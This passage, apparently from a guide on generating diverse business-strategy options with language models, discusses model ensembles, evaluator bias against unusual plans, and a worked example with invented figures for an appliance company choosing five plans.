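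*Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) found that mixing all the models did worse than the best single model on three of four tasks. Choosing models that complemented one another beat the best single model on two tasks and did worse on the other two, always by small margins. According to *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), giving two models' votes equal weight works when the models are similar in strength and make different mistakes. In a pair with a wide gap in strength, the weaker model helped only when its vote had between a twelfth and a sixth of the weight.

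A quality standard also helps when choosing the models. In *You're Hired*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) picked teams of four from ten small models, which then revised a shared draft. On school mathematics, the most varied team, chosen without regard to strength, scored 12.2%. Random teams averaged 45.4%, and the best single model scored 65.6%. Pairing the two strongest models with the two least similar to them gave 60.8%, while pairing them with similar models gave 72.2%. On programming, adding dissimilar models did better, scoring 45.8% against 25.5% for similar ones. Leaving out weak models is therefore sensible on most tasks, but whether the strong models should differ has to be tested on each task.

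For a menu of plans, this evidence favours using two or three models of similar strength and keeping their plans separate. A director who asks for a single plan that combines the best of all five plans would probably lose what made each one different.

### Real losses and dislike of the unfamiliar

When varied plans get lower scores, the plans may be worse, or the evaluator may be marking them down for being unfamiliar. The product ideas provide some evidence that quality can actually fall. Terwiesch and colleagues found that the farther a student's idea was from any of GPT-4's, the less people wanted to buy it. Purchase intent was about 2.9 percentage points lower for each extra 0.1 of distance between embeddings.

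Polished writing does not explain GPT-4's advantage, since rewriting the students' ideas in GPT-4's style barely changed purchase intent. A general dislike of novelty probably does not explain it either, because ideas rated as more novel had only slightly lower purchase intent, and the relationship was not statistically significant. But potential buyers were judging products for themselves, whereas managers judging a strategy have to predict other people's behaviour and may mistake what is familiar for what will work. AI evaluators may make the same mistake.

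A company can test whether its evaluator is biased against unusual plans by having it score ten disguised plans that worked at other companies, five conventional and five unusual, without knowing the outcomes. Suppose the unusual plans score one point lower on average, although they were equally successful. If the company's own unusual plans then score 1.5 points below its conventional ones, about one point of that gap may be bias and only half a point a real loss of quality. Ten cases can give only a rough estimate, so it is also worth asking for the reason behind each low score. Someone can check an objection like "The factory cannot make that many units", while "That isn't the kind of company we are" may only express discomfort.

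### Assembling one menu

Suppose the appliance company has 18 months and at most €5 million to replace the sales it lost to cheaper rivals. The director will read five plans. Two managers will score 40 one-sentence outlines, which should take each about an hour and a half. The numbers in this example are invented.

The managers set the quality floor before they see any outlines, so they cannot adjust it to suit a favourite. An outline must fit the budget and the deadline and must not break a contract. It must also score at least 5 out of 10 under at least one of two assumptions: that former customers would pay more, or that they will buy only the cheapest appliance. Requiring a 5 under both would exclude the premium and low-price ranges, which are the plans that differ most.

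They then divide the 40 outlines among several techniques. Nearly half come from lists that two strong models draft and revise, because lists produce usable outlines with little effort. Riskier techniques get smaller shares. If the second model were much weaker than the first, it would supply perhaps four outlines instead of eight.

| Source | Outlines | Above the floor | Approaches not found in the rows above |
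|---|---|---|---|
| List from the strongest model | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| List from another developer's model | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Eight personas, one session each | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Six constraints, one session each | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Sessions told that customers have less money | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Four managers who have not seen the other outlines | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 31 | 10 |

Four of the nine rejected outlines cost too much or take too long, and five score below 5. The personas have a higher failure rate than the lists, but they add two new approaches. The last column depends on the order of the rows because each approach is counted only for the first source that produced it.

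To remove duplicates, a person sorts the 31 remaining outlines from highest to lowest by each outline's better score. They then work down the list, keeping each outline unless it would work the same way as one they have already kept. This leaves the highest-scoring version of each of the ten approaches and takes at most 255 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 465. Liu and colleagues automated a similar procedure with a classifier, but it agreed with people on only 79% to 88% of pairs, so for a list this short a person should decide which outlines are duplicates.

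The managers now cut ten approaches to five. They first take the best outline on each assumption, and then the outlines with the highest average over both. These are the top five and the first reserve:

| Outline | Score if customers would pay more | Score if they will buy only the cheapest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium range | 8 | 3 | List, strongest model |
| Own-brand appliances for supermarkets | 6 | 8 | List, second model |
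| Repairs for every make of appliance | 6 | 7 | Constraint: change no product |
| Appliances rented to landlords | 7 | 5 | Persona: hospital porter in a rented flat |
| Appliances for small hotels and cafés | 6 | 6 | A manager |
| Reserve: basic low-price range | 4 | 7 | Opposing assumption |

A fresh session expands each of the five outlines into a two-page plan, and the managers score the plans again. Some scores are likely to fall, because an outline can reach the top five through an error in its favor. In this case, the repair plan turns out to need 40 technicians, and the company has six. Its two scores both drop to 4, so the basic low-price range replaces it. The managers then check the five plans for shared assumptions before the director sees them.

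For every outline, including the rejected ones, the company records the model and its version, the date, the full prompt, the temperature, the briefing and each score. The director should not see this record before choosing, since knowing that a manager or a particular model produced a plan could influence the choice. Afterwards, the company can use the record to decide which sources are worth using again. In this example, the list from the strongest model supplied four of the ten approaches but only one of the final five plans. One decision is too little evidence to drop a technique, but a pattern over five or six would be informative.

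### When to stop diversifying

Variety has diminishing returns. With five plans and $\sigma$ at 1 point, reducing the correlation from 0.8 to 0.2 adds 0.52 points to the expected best, while reducing it from 0.2 to 0 adds only 0.12. Going from five plans to ten at a correlation of 0.2 adds 0.34 points but doubles the number of plans to read.

The number of approaches that have appeared only once gives a rough idea of how many remain to be found. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the chance that the next acceptable outline contains a new approach is about equal to the share of acceptable outlines whose approach has appeared only once. If four of the 31 acceptable outlines have unique approaches, that chance is 4/31, or 13%. Ten more outlines from the same mix of sources would yield about eight acceptable ones and about one new approach. A company making a €5 million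 decision would probably request them. If only one outline were unique, the managers would have to score about 40 more to find one new approach, and could reasonably stop. The estimate covers only approaches that these sources can produce, not those a new source might add.

A new approach may still not deserve a place on the menu. Maryanskyy and colleagues give the change in expected quality from adding one more candidate as

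$$\delta = s\,\Delta O + (1-s)\,\Delta M$$

where $\Delta O$ is the change in the expected best and $\Delta M$ is the change in the average. Suppose a sixth plan would raise the expected best by 0.1 points and lower the average by 0.2. With an evaluator whose skill is 0.8, the result is a gain of 0.04 points. With a skill of 0.5, it is a loss of 0.05. The formula leaves out the value of seeing a possibility and rejecting it, so a director who wants coverage might include the sixth plan anyway.

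### When to ask people

When the outlines propose different remedies but share one diagnosis, people should supply the starting problems. If all 40 outlines assume that price drove customers away, more personas may only produce more responses to price. The company could instead ask ten people in repairs, sales and customer service to each name two problems they have seen customers have, then use twenty sessions to propose a plan for each problem. The staff might mention something no briefing document covered, such as spare parts that take six weeks to arrive. GPT-4o's product ideas became more varied when students supplied the needs to address.

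People should supply complete options when the plan depends on something they know and the planners don't, such as that a supplier wants to sell its business. It is also worth asking people for options when the menu covers few of the approaches on a list from another source. Their options have to meet the same minimum standard as the others. Students' ideas were less appealing on average than GPT-4's, but five of the best 40 came from students.

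The director can also contribute a plan, ideally before reading any others, because the first few plans are likely to narrow what comes to mind. Twenty minutes is enough to draft a paragraph. A fresh session can then write it up in the same format as the rest, so the managers can score it without knowing whose it is.
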